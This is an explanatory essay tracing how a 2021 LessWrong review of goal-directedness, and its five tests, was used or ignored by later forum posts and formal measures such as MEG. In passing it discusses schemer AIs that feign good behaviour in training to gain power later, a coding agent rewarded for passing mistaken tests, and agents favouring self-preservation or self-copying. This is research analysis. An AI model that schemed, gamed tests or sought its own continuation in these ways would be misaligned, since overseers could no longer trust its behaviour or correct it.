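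Shimi's judgments on his own work date mostly from August 2021. A later LessWrong reviewer of *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* wanted to see a full retrospective. Shimi said he could probably write one after some rereading, and asked what would be of interest. The reviewer suggested he cover what he had done right and wrong in his methods, and what he would now advise someone who had produced similar work. LessWrong's list doesn't include such a post.

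## Which later forum posts used the reviews

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, which Mark Xu posted seven weeks after the review appeared, makes the clearest use of the five tests by someone outside the review's team. Xu, who was doing research at MIRI with guidance from Evan Hubinger, thought that most discussion of goal-directedness had been about behavior. Xu tried to give a parallel account of structure by rewriting the tests to be about what happens inside a system.

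### Xu's structural versions of the tests

Xu uses automata to show that a description can fit a machine's behavior without fitting its internal workings. Suppose a machine must accept a string of zeros and ones whenever the tenth symbol from the end is a one. A nondeterministic automaton can guess when it is ten symbols from the end, so it needs only 11 states. A deterministic one has to remember the last ten symbols, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states. Xu calls a machine *behaviorally* nondeterministic if its behavior is simpler to describe as that of a nondeterministic automaton, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if it works like one inside. The machine with 1,024 states is behaviorally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic.

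A system is behaviorally goal-directed if goals predict its behavior better than other explanations do. It is mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal.

Xu quoted the tests from the summary in Shah's newsletter instead of from the review itself, and they had already changed on the way.

| Test | The review's demand on a definition | Shah's summary | Xu's structural version |
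|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Restrict which utility functions count, or use another kind of goal | The space of goals should not be too large | The parts of the system that make up its goals should be compact |
| Explainability | Explaining a system by its goal should have a greater advantage the more goal-directed it is | Call a system goal-directed when this helps to explain and predict its behavior | Call it goal-directed when this helps to explain and predict its internal mechanisms |
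| Generalization | Should increase with goal-directedness | The system should adapt to changes and keep pursuing its goal | Its optimization process should work in a broad range of environments |
| Far-sightedness | The timescale of goals should increase with goal-directedness | The system should consider long-term consequences | Dropped |
| Competence | Require only minimal ideal accomplishment, but efficiency should increase with goal-directedness | The more goal-directed, the more efficient | The more goal-directed, the more efficiently it pursues its goal |

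Shah's versions are easier to read, but some of them change what the tests require. The review's far-sightedness test compares systems, so a definition could pass it while counting the short-sighted cleaning robot as somewhat goal-directed. In the summary, it sounds like a condition that the robot fails outright. The summary also leaves out half of the competence test, the part about needing only a minimum of ability.

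Xu restored some of this by arranging the properties in a hierarchy, with the aim of explaining behavior at the top. Explaining behavior requires a "low-entropy distribution over possible goals" and enough competence for the system to achieve them. The first covers how the goals generalize, including whether they extend to long periods or large scales. The second covers how directly the system achieves its goal. Xu's account of behavior therefore still includes far-sightedness, though the structural account does not.

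Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If an observer thinks a robot is equally likely to have any of four goals, the entropy is 2 bits. If the observer gives one goal a 97% probability and the others 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. Shimi couldn't understand this part of the post and asked whether Xu meant the prior probabilities an observer would use to infer a goal.

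On either reading, requiring low entropy differs from the review's first test, which restricts what may count as a goal. If an observer is certain that a system's only goal is to pick actions starting with the letter A, the entropy is zero, even though the test was meant to exclude that goal. But requiring low entropy might help where the review's test doesn't. If a cat sits at a mousehole and would also go after cream, both goals are ordinary, and the observer would have to find out which one the cat has to meet the requirement.

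### The conjectures about behavior and mechanism

Having described two kinds of goal-directedness, Xu conjectured that the first leads to the second, so that a behaviorally goal-directed system will also be mechanistically goal-directed. More specific conjectures come under this one:

- A system that tends to achieve its goal will contain explicit optimization. If it does so efficiently, it will apply a lot of optimization power, and if it does so reliably, its optimization will be robust.
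- A system that appears to have a goal from a low-entropy distribution will represent that goal explicitly. If the goal generalizes in a desirable way, the system will represent it in high-level concepts.
- A goal that is large in scale and covers a long period will be simple.

Xu considered the last conjecture to be of a different type, but useful for estimating how likely deceptive systems are.

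All of them hold only under certain assumptions, such as a sufficiently complicated goal and a sufficiently diverse environment. Shah's tic-tac-toe players show why diversity matters. The game has 5,478 legal positions, so a player can use a small table of moves for one set of rules and do no optimization during play. A table for a thousand sets of rules would need more than five million entries, while the minimax player would need only the rules. In a diverse enough environment, no real system could store the table.

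A system might still work using something between a table and a search. Xu asked whether a large collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments, and how much "cached optimization" such rules could hold. Shah thought AlphaZero still seemed fairly goal-directed with its search turned off, which suggests that the rules can hold quite a lot, at least within a single game. The researcher Scott Garrabrant had asked nearly the same question in a 2019 LessWrong post, "Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?"

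Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures, at least for systems that are competent and generalize well enough. He thought mechanistically goal-directed systems were behaviorally goal-directed ones that had reached a certain level of competence. At that level, he suggested, a simple model of the optimization may predict a system better than the intentional stance. For instance, if you know that a chess program searches exactly six moves ahead, you can predict mistakes that you couldn't predict from "it wants to win." But then a system could do worse on the explainability test just as it acquired a clear internal goal, which is hard to reconcile with using that test to measure goal-directedness.

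Shimi and Xu also disagreed about how much a system's behavior reveals about its internal workings. Xu gave the example of a maze-solver that might use either good rules of thumb or a systematic search. Shimi replied that the two would behave alike only in the mazes people had tried, not in *every* maze. That is true of most real programs, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to trust a system after a limited number of trials. Looking inside the system is useful to that person, even if behavior could in principle show which method it uses.

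Xu left far-sightedness out of the structural version because it makes a system more dangerous but not more goal-directed. He added that far-sighted and near-sighted agents can differ mechanistically by as little as one discount parameter. Shimi found this funny because he thought far-sightedness had more to do with internal structure than with behavior. The cleaning robot example supports him to some extent. Someone who can read the robot's program can look up its discount factor, whereas an observer has to offer it a choice between cleaning now and building a helper. This shows that far-sightedness is easier to find inside a system, but it doesn't show that far-sightedness is part of being goal-directed.

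### How the tests became properties

Shah's newsletter first introduced the five tests as properties "that should be true for a system to be described as goal-directed". Shimi objected that the reviewers had only extracted them from the literature. Shah then reported, in a comment on the *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, that he had changed the wording to concepts "identified in the literature as properties of goal-directed systems".

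The new sentence attributes the claim to other people, but it still describes the five as properties of systems rather than tests of definitions. The items below it still state what "a goal-directed system should" do, so a reader of either version could easily get the same idea. Xu introduced the list as five properties that behaviorally goal-directed systems *have*, and added "behavioral" or "behaviorally" in brackets to every item. These additions narrowed the tests, which the reviewers had also applied to Ngo's structural definition.

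Shah's summary also mistakenly said that people often understand goal-directedness as behavioral and optimization as mechanistic. Shimi pointed out that the review describes behavioral and mechanistic views of both concepts, and Shah deleted the sentence. Xu's post then made a similar mistake, saying that discussion of goal-directedness had focused on behavior, and Shimi cited Ngo's definition as a counterexample.

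He did so in a comment two and a half hours after Xu's post appeared. He also asked Xu to credit Campolo and Collman, since the post named only Shimi. He explained again that the literature focuses and agrees on the five properties, and that the reviewers were not claiming they were all necessary or equally important. His is still the only comment under the post, and the text has not changed.

The misdescription did little harm in Xu's case. Shimi had said the tests were meant to force people to discuss certain matters when defining goal-directedness, and Xu did discuss them. Xu kept four of the tests, rewrote them for a different kind of definition, and gave a reason for rejecting the fifth, far-sightedness. Someone who took the list as an agreed account of what goal-directed systems are like would have had less reason to question that test.

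Four later posts link to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, the last in December 2021, and Xu's versions didn't become a new standard.

### Who linked to the reviews

As of July 2026, the review's page lists 22 incoming links. Three come from comments, and four posts appear twice because they are also on the Effective Altruism Forum. That leaves 15 different posts: six from 2021, two from 2022, four from 2023, one from 2024 and two from 2025, the latest in March. The list is incomplete, since it omits Shimi's own formulas of March 2021, which grew out of the review.

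Some of the 15 are clearly about other things. They include a list of grant recommendations, a five-point explanation of AI alignment, and a post on how average people can contribute to AI safety. Others come from people already involved in the discussion. These include Shimi's reply to Kokotajlo, Shah's newsletter, and the LessWrong post in which Morgan Rogers announced the project that Shimi supervised. *ParaScopes* (2025), which also links to the review, studies whether language models plan what they will write. It tries to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model is already preparing its next paragraph. This is close to the planning that Ngo's definition requires, but the link alone doesn't show that the tests influenced the study.

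The 38 entries under Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* come from 27 different posts. Twenty of these, including the review itself, had appeared by the day the review was published, two years after Shah's post. Only seven are later, compared with 15 for the review, so Shah's higher total doesn't show that forum writers preferred his work. People still link to Shah's post, most recently in December 2025 and February 2026, almost a year after the last post on the review's list.

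Only one post, Shimi's reply to Kokotajlo of 19 January 2021, is on both lists. This suggests that later writers did not usually cite the review alongside Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. They may still have known both works. The count leaves out links to Shah's other posts, such as the one on coherence arguments, and Xu quoted Shah's summary of the review without linking to *Intuitions*.

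LessWrong also has a topic page on goal-directedness, which lists the review first, although the review has 80 karma and a post near the bottom has 348. As of June 2026, the page lists 75 posts published after the review, and only six of them are among the 15 that link to it. Many of the rest don't need a definition. For instance, several describe experiments in which someone prompted GPT-4 and looked for signs of self-interest.

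The page's own definitions do not use the tests either. The page, last edited in December 2024, describes a goal as "a world-state that an agent tries to achieve". This excludes goals like that of the author in Ngo's example, who wants readers for a thousand years. The definition also allows any state to be a goal, including "the state in which the robot has just twitched left, left and right". The reviewers' first test was meant to make people deal with such cases, and the page's first link leads to a discussion of them.

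### Definitions written after the review

The best evidence of whether anyone used the tests comes from later posts that had to define a goal or an agent, since links are a poor guide. The table compares Xu's post with five of these.

| Post | Date | Cites *Intuitions* | Cites the review | Uses the tests | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | March 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | A goal and a process that pursues it, separable inside the system |
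| Koch | August 2021 | No | In a footnote | No | The intentional stance reliably predicts the system |
| Sourbut | June 2022 | No | No | No | The system proposes options, weighs them and acts on the result |
| Conjecture researchers | November 2022 | No | No | No | A search that narrows many candidates down to one that meets a target |
| Carlsmith | November 2023 | No | No | No | Competent pursuit of the goal in new situations, and reasoning about means |
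| *The behavioral selection model* | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | A pattern that favors actions it expects to lead to some result |

Jack Koch, who had more contact with the reviewers than most, wrote *Grokking the Intentional Stance* as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Ngo mentored Koch, and Shimi commented on drafts. The post cites the review only in its first footnote, as the most detailed summary of Dennett that Koch could find. Koch preferred to start from Dennett because Dennett's intentional strategy was the clearest description Koch knew of how people come to see something as an agent.

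Koch accepted something like the explainability test as the whole definition and treated questions about internal structure as secondary. On this view, a text-predicting model is an agent if it seems like one and nobody has an equally good alternative explanation of what it does. Koch thought that one could add conditions about internal structure for advanced neural networks, and that the resulting definition would cover fewer systems but allow more predictions about them.

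The review had found Dennett's account of goals disappointing, and Koch ran into a related difficulty. Dennett would first attribute basic desires, such as survival, but an AI system may have none of these. Attributing beliefs to it requires knowing what it cares about, and attributing many of its desires requires knowing what it believes. Koch noted that this circularity is harder to escape with an AI than with a person, but didn't propose a solution.

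Shah raised a different objection in the comments on Koch's post, *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. He wrote that someone who equates agency with the intentional stance should conclude that AI risk "wasn't actually about agency". In his view, anyone arguing for AI risk has to explain why a system would start to do something new and disastrous once deployed, and people usually answer that it will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" just means a system whose behavior can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it, one still has to explain why those predictions work. Shah had made much the same complaint about explainability when he read the draft of the review.

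### What counts as a goal, again

The problem behind the review's first test also comes up in three of the posts that don't cite the review. Oliver Sourbut's *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022) introduces a set of posts that offer a new framework, with tentative terms, for better predicting what goal-directed systems will do in unfamiliar situations. Sourbut developed the terms by looking for what animals, plants, bureaucracies, natural selection and other such systems have in common. The reviewers had instead started by collecting other writers' intuitions.

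Sourbut defines a *deliberation* as a process that proposes some options, promotes or demotes each of them, and turns the result into action. A *reaction* is a deliberation with only one option. Shah's minimax player deliberates, because it considers several moves and compares them, while the table player reacts. The framework also gives a reason for self-preservation. A system that can't finish its task in one round of deliberation will do better if there are later rounds directed at the same thing, and it can make sure of that by surviving, copying itself, or delegating to another system.

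Almost anything qualifies as a reaction in Sourbut's analysis, even a rock, which always proposes to do what a rock would do. Sourbut thought this acceptable because the useful distinction is between reactions and proper deliberations, but acknowledged that the analysis was speculative and felt somewhat vacuous. The analysis also barely covers how to determine a system's goals. It classifies an agent that considers a hundred actions and picks one beginning with the letter A as a proper deliberator, just like the minimax player.

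Researchers at the AI company Conjecture had a similar difficulty in November 2022, when they discussed how to look for search processes inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They began with the two meanings of optimization that the review had compared. Flint's definition, under which a system optimizes if it pushes things into a small set of target states, seemed too broad for what happens inside a network. An image classifier, for example, reduces many different pictures to a single label, but this isn't the kind of optimization that worries people. The other meaning, "internal search", seemed closer, but they had trouble defining search.

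They suggested measuring optimization in bits. A process that finds one solution among 2^N candidates does N bits of optimization, so finding one among 1,024 takes 10 bits. But the process doesn't have to examine all 1,024. A chess master sees groups of pieces as single units and never thinks about most arrangements. If this leaves 64 of the 1,024 candidates, the master has done 4 of the 10 bits before comparing any of them. A researcher who looked inside a network only for a list of candidates with scores would miss that part of the search. They might miss all of it if the network searches through constraints or subproblems instead of solutions.

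They were most concerned with search whose target can change, as when a person uses the same abilities to plan a trip and then a dinner. They hoped to find the target as a separate part of the network, much as Xu wanted to separate the goal from the process pursuing it, but admitted they didn't know what form a learned target would take. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) concluded that the whole approach was so "conceptually fraught" that it might not be worth pursuing.

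*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) avoids the problem by not restricting what counts as a goal. It defines a motivation as a pattern in an AI's processing that favors whatever actions it believes will lead to some result X. X can be a world full of paper clips or a piece of code in which every opening bracket has a closing one. The post says that having motivations doesn't make an AI "goal-directed in the intuitive sense". It is the only post in the table that links to Shah's *Intuitions*, and neither post defines the intuitive sense.

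It does not need a definition because it is meant to predict which motivations will survive training. Suppose a coding agent earns a point for each of 20 tests that its program passes, and two of the tests are mistaken. An agent motivated to pass only the correct tests earns 18 points, while one motivated by reward also passes the mistaken tests and earns 20, so training favors the second agent, other things being equal. These scores do not depend on whether the motivation is simple, far-sighted or worth calling a goal. A very narrow motivation can also survive if it earns reward in the situations where it is active.

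### Behavior in new situations

Generalization appears in the later posts more often than any other idea from the review. According to the behavioral selection model, an AI with many narrow motivations will do worse in unfamiliar training tasks than one with a broad motivation such as seeking reward, so varied training should favor the broad one. But in the post's account, training may not be varied enough for this. If developers use only a handful of ways to calculate reward, an AI could do perfectly well with one narrow motivation for each.

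Carlsmith made a related point in a 2023 report on *schemers*, AI systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He distinguished a "clean" kind of goal-directedness, in which the goal is separate from a general ability to pursue goals, from a "messy" kind that arises from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb. Needing to cope with many environments favors explicit reasoning about means and ends, while needing to be fast in a few favors rules of thumb. He thought humans were somewhere in the middle, and said he wasn't fully clear about the distinction.

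Carlsmith doubted that, in messy systems, a schemer would do its training tasks as well as a system that really cared about them. The clean picture makes equal performance easy to assume, because both would apply the same abilities. He imagined two equally capable people who work on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob cares about animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities. Bob tries his best but is slower, because he is gentler with the animals and their suffering distracts him. If AI systems are like Bob, a hidden goal may make their performance slightly worse, which would make schemers a little easier to detect or less likely to survive training.

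Carlsmith didn't cite the review, but he stated his assumptions about goals. The systems in his report must behave competently in new situations, in ways that can be predicted from their goals, and they must reason about means well enough for arguments about instrumental convergence to apply to them. The first assumption combines the review's generalization and explainability tests. He arrived at the second by asking what the argument about risk requires, which is how Kokotajlo had wanted the reviewers to choose a definition.

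Carlsmith said he didn't examine the concept further because he wanted to separate the question of whether to expect goal-directed AI at all from the question of which goals it would have, and his report was about the second. He acknowledged that the two questions aren't fully separate, because scheming may require more goal-directedness than the training tasks do. For example, AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft, adapts well enough to win but is brittle in other ways, and it would have to be far more goal-directed to win as part of a long-term plan for power. Carlsmith listed confusion about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how the discussion of alignment as a whole might be substantially misguided.

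## Whether formal measures of 2022–2026 drew on the reviews

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) cites the 2021 review four times but never applies its five tests. (Dylan Xu is not the Mark Xu who rewrote the tests in 2021.) It cites the review as a collection of earlier definitions, for the idea that goals are concepts in an agent's model of the world, for what the word "agency" suggests, and, along with other works, for the claim that a poor understanding of goal-directedness holds back work on misaligned AI.

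Xu and Rivera mainly wanted a number that researchers could at least estimate for a trained system. The most rigorous definitions they knew were hard to calculate outside toy settings. Kosoy's formula, for instance, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

### Policies that random goals would produce

Xu and Rivera compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to choose an action at random for every situation. The other is to assign random rewards and then find a policy that does best by them. The goal-directedness of a policy π is how much likelier the second method is to produce it:

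```
G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)
```

For example, a robot in a house with two rooms, A and B, can stay or cross to the other room at each step. It therefore has four policies, and choosing actions at random gives each policy a probability of 1/4. Each of the four possible moves has a random reward between −1 and 1, and later rewards count almost as much as the next one.

| Policy | Probability that it is best | G |
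|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Go to B and stay there | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Keep crossing | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The last policy scores so badly because the two rooms are almost never equally good, and a patient robot would leave the worse one. If the robot cared only about the next reward, all four policies would be equally likely and would score exactly 1, so in this house the measure works only if we assume the robot is somewhat far-sighted. Xu and Rivera also give what they call a loose argument that short-sighted policies tend to score low.

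They reasoned that a policy which is good for many reward functions can generalize, but this doesn't follow. The robot that goes to A and stays there will keep doing so after someone moves all the rewards to B, just as Shah's lookup-table player keeps making its old moves when the rules change.

Nobody can list every reward function for a realistic task, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a policy probability *p* of having come from random rewards, G is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 80% gives a G of 4.

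The project's first forum post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, begins with the problem Shah had described in 2018, that every policy is optimal for some reward function. It responds by favoring simple reward functions, which in practice means ones that reward only a few moves. This is a reasonable answer to the review's test of what counts as a goal, but Xu and Rivera don't mention the test and instead compare their solution with Kosoy's penalty for complex utility functions.

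### What the classifiers learned

The first experiment used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature for classifying where a policy came from was how often it stayed in one state forever. Policies that came from rewards did this less often and kept more options open, as Turner's work on power-seeking had predicted. The classifiers couldn't reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones.

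The next experiments used Taxi, a simple game in which a cab picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. As a check, the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions in well-trained policies so that the cab got stuck in loops. According to *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, the project's second forum post, the classifiers' ratings matched the researchers' intuitions. In a similar check in the later paper, the spoiled policies scored about the same as the originals. Xu and Rivera then scrambled every action, but kept the cab still wherever it had been still before. The rating didn't change, which they took as strong evidence that the classifier was measuring something like how often the cab stays put.

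The review's explainability test would have been useful here. A list of moves explains a cab with scrambled moves at least as well as any sensible goal does, so a measure that doesn't distinguish that cab from a good cab driver isn't measuring goal-directedness as the review describes it.

Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2 on school mathematics problems. Some versions got feedback on every token (roughly, every word) and others on a single random token. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell the two kinds apart, and it still worked when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This is evidence that sparse feedback changes a model's internal activity in a detectable way, but it doesn't show that sparse feedback makes a model pursue goals. Xu and Rivera acknowledged that they had no reliable examples to check their measure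 against.

The forum writers who influenced the paper were mostly people other than the reviewers. The paper compares its definition with Kosoy's and takes the idea of spoiling the cab's policies from a 2024 post by Wentworth. Richard Ngo mentored the project and Daniel Kokotajlo commented on drafts. Both had argued with Shimi about the review's method in 2021. The reference list includes two papers that Shah helped write, but none of his posts on goal-directedness.

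### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera's paper was a workshop poster at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. MacDermott and colleagues presented *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) at the main conference. They cite neither the 2021 review nor Shah's posts.

MEG measures how much better you can predict a system by assuming it has a certain goal. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at either the left or right end, with equal probability, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

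1. Assume that the mouse wants the cheese, without assuming how good it is at getting it.
2. For each possible rate of success, make the prediction that is otherwise as random as possible. This is the "maximum entropy" in the name.
3. Find the prediction that best fits the mouse. Here it is "80% toward the cheese, 20% away".
4. Compare it with a coin toss. It does better by about 0.28 bits per choice, which is the mouse's MEG.

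A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit, and one that moves at random has a MEG of 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG meets three requirements. One is that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any nonzero number, doesn't change MEG. MEG therefore avoids the fault that Wentworth found in Shimi's formulas of March 2021. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, adding 9 makes them worth 10 and 8. This changes neither the success rates the mouse can have nor the most random prediction for each rate, so its score is still 0.28.

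MacDermott and colleagues required that shifting or rescaling the utility function leave their measure unchanged, because utility functions usually have no fixed zero or unit. A standard method for inferring goals from behavior doesn't meet this requirement. It would predict that the mouse goes to the cheese about 88% of the time, and doubling the utility function would raise this to 98%. A mouse that always finds the cheese would then seem more goal-directed, although nothing about it had changed. The reason they gave for requiring invariance is a textbook one, so they could have arrived at it without seeing Wentworth's objection.

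Oddly, a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also gets a full bit for the goal of having it, because the measure allows multiplying by −1. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such a mouse a negative score if this seems wrong.

Another requirement is that MEG should be lowest for random behavior and highest for a uniquely optimal policy. The last requirement is that a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect. Hoagy proposed nearly the same restriction on the forums, and the review reported it when discussing what counts as a goal. But anyone who thinks of a goal as a cause of behavior would probably want this requirement too.

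### How MEG does on the five tests

MEG also faces Shah's problem of what counts as a goal. If utility functions may depend on the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure needs a way to avoid this. They let the user choose which facts the goal may be about, such as where the mouse ends up, and leave out the mouse's actions. Shimi had suggested a very similar way to exclude an agent that likes actions starting with the letter A. A user who leaves out the system's actual goal may get a misleadingly low score.

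MEG meets only half of the explainability test. Like the reviewers, MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett and ask how well a goal predicts behavior. But they compare the goal's predictions with random chance, whereas the review requires an advantage over a mechanical explanation. If the cheese is always on the left, MEG assigns a full bit of goal-directedness to a mouse that can only turn left, although "it always turns left" predicts the mouse's behavior just as well.

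The measure does worse on generalization because it scores a system only in the situations the system encounters. Shah's two tic-tac-toe players make the same moves under the usual rules, so they would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that changing the environment might separate a system's true goals from ones that happen to fit its behavior.

MEG gives no special credit for looking far ahead. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later event only through certain earlier ones, it is at least as goal-directed toward the earlier events as toward the later one. They write that an agent with a goal for next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". An observer can therefore look for goal-directedness without waiting a week, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the system has a goal for next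 week, which the reviewers' far-sightedness test was meant to detect.

The competence test is a closer match. MEG allows for every level of success, so an unskilled system can still count as somewhat goal-directed. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, the score fell towards zero as random moves replaced good ones. It also fell when the task got easier, although not at every step. For optimal policies, it was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying, and Shimi's formulas included a deduction for the same reason. As with the odds in *Agents and Devices*, a higher score may mean only that there was more to observe. MacDermott and colleagues make this point when they describe MEG as the *evidence* that some set of facts provides.

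### Systems that would act differently

MEG grew out of *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton, MacDermott, Tom Everitt and others, which defined an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A mouse, for example, is an agent if it would turn right when turning right started to lead to the cheese. This is close to the review's generalization test, and closer still to Dickinson's requirement that an animal's action should depend on whether it still causes the outcome. The reviewers assumed that goal-directedness comes in levels, but this definition gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues found that the answer also depends on how one draws the diagram of causes. The method finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse example but not in another diagram of the same situation. MEG replaced the yes-or-no answer with a scale, but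 it no longer focuses on what a system would do in changed circumstances.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard divide work on goal-directedness into behavioral approaches, with MEG as the main example, and mechanistic ones, represented by Xu and Rivera's classifiers. Forum writers had been making this division for years, and Mark Xu had based a whole post on it. None of the 35 works that Rajcic and Søgaard cite is a forum post. Their closest citation to the forum writing is Xu and Rivera's paper, which would have led them to the review. That paper also fits their division badly, because Xu and Rivera describe their definition as agnostic about a system's internal structure and use internal activity only to estimate goal-directedness.

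Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to MEG are about strange cases. If there is no cheese, a stone replaces the mouse, or a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns, then random behavior is as good as any other. They admit that the requirement about causal influence may deal with the first two cases, but think the black hole case depends on how the model is set up. It doesn't seem to, because when every policy does equally well, MEG allows only the random prediction and the score is zero. They reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a stone's behavior should score zero.

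Their objection about detail is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. For any goal one can describe, the mouse's behavior may also fit a version with one more condition. This is the old philosophical problem of the cat at the mousehole, and it counts against the five tests as much as against MEG.

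They also object that MEG treats the rest of the world as if it had no goals. If two mice race for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. The review didn't consider this either. Its generalization test covers changes in the environment but doesn't specifically address rivals.

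Rajcic and Søgaard use an experiment to argue against mechanistic approaches. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train a second program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense used in this debate, and Xu and Rivera had looked at activity rather than raw weights. The program's failure is also poor evidence that networks don't encode goals.

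Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's model. Under Dennett's stance, two observers may explain a system by different goals and both predict it well. This seems right, and MacDermott and colleagues had already admitted that their score depends on which facts the user chooses. But the score isn't arbitrary, because two people who agree on the facts, the goals to consider and the situations to test will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful tools, but would rather watch how goal-directed behavior emerges when several agents interact in a simulation.

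They also discuss *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models*, a 2025 paper by Everitt, Shah and others. The team first measured what a model could do, then how fully it used those abilities on a task. For example, if a model can do each of two necessary steps 80% of the time, it should complete the whole task about 64% of the time. If it completes the task only 32% of the time, it isn't fully using its abilities. This is a way to separate trying from succeeding, which was Shimi's aim in *Focus*. A measure that accounts for a system's abilities could meet objections like Shah's example of the bitter fruit.

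### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 a research team announced on the forums that it was developing a general method for detecting goals in AI systems. The first resulting paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), cites neither the review nor Shah's posts. Its only forum source is a 2025 post by Wentworth and David Lorell on instrumental goals.

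Arghal and colleagues set two requirements for a measure of goal-directedness. It should distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goals, and it should use information about the system's internals, because a system with bad goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. The reviewers' competence test covers part of the first requirement. Ngo had raised the concern behind the second in 2021.

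In the experiment, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, as the generalization test would lead one to expect. A second network was then trained to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, how the model represented the positions of itself, the goal and the walls. The most relevant result is that, on average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves were right according to this reconstructed map.

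Without evidence of this type, observers applying the competence test could excuse a chess beginner's every blunder by inventing beliefs for her. A map taken from inside the system is at least partly independent of the move it is meant to explain. The evidence isn't strong yet. With only four possible moves, some wrong ones will fit the map by luck, and overall the true grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the map did. Simple changes to the internal activity also did not reliably change the model's behavior.

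*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes its own criteria, which are meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store goal information and keep it stable. This is again the distinction between behavioral and structural definitions. The tests involve intervening on the system.

### Shared sources

Some of these measures resemble the five tests without any sign that their authors used them. The reference lists suggest why.

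| Paper | Cites the 2021 review | Cites Shah's posts | Cites Dennett | Cites *Agents and Devices* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Rivera | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rajcic and Søgaard | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arghal and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

The reviewers took their explainability test largely from Dennett, so a later measure that rewards good predictions probably also derives from Dennett rather than from the review. The problem of trivial utility functions may likewise have reached the later papers from another source. Three of the four cite a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on inferring rewards from behavior, a field in which researchers have long known that many reward functions fit the same behavior.

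Better evidence of influence would be a later paper's use of an idea specific to the review. Two candidates are the review's distinction between minimal success and increasing efficiency, and its requirement that goals be far-sighted. None of the four papers requires either. Xu and Rivera come closest with their argument about short-sighted policies, but they offer it to answer the possible objection that a system might pursue goals and still be too short-sighted to be dangerous.
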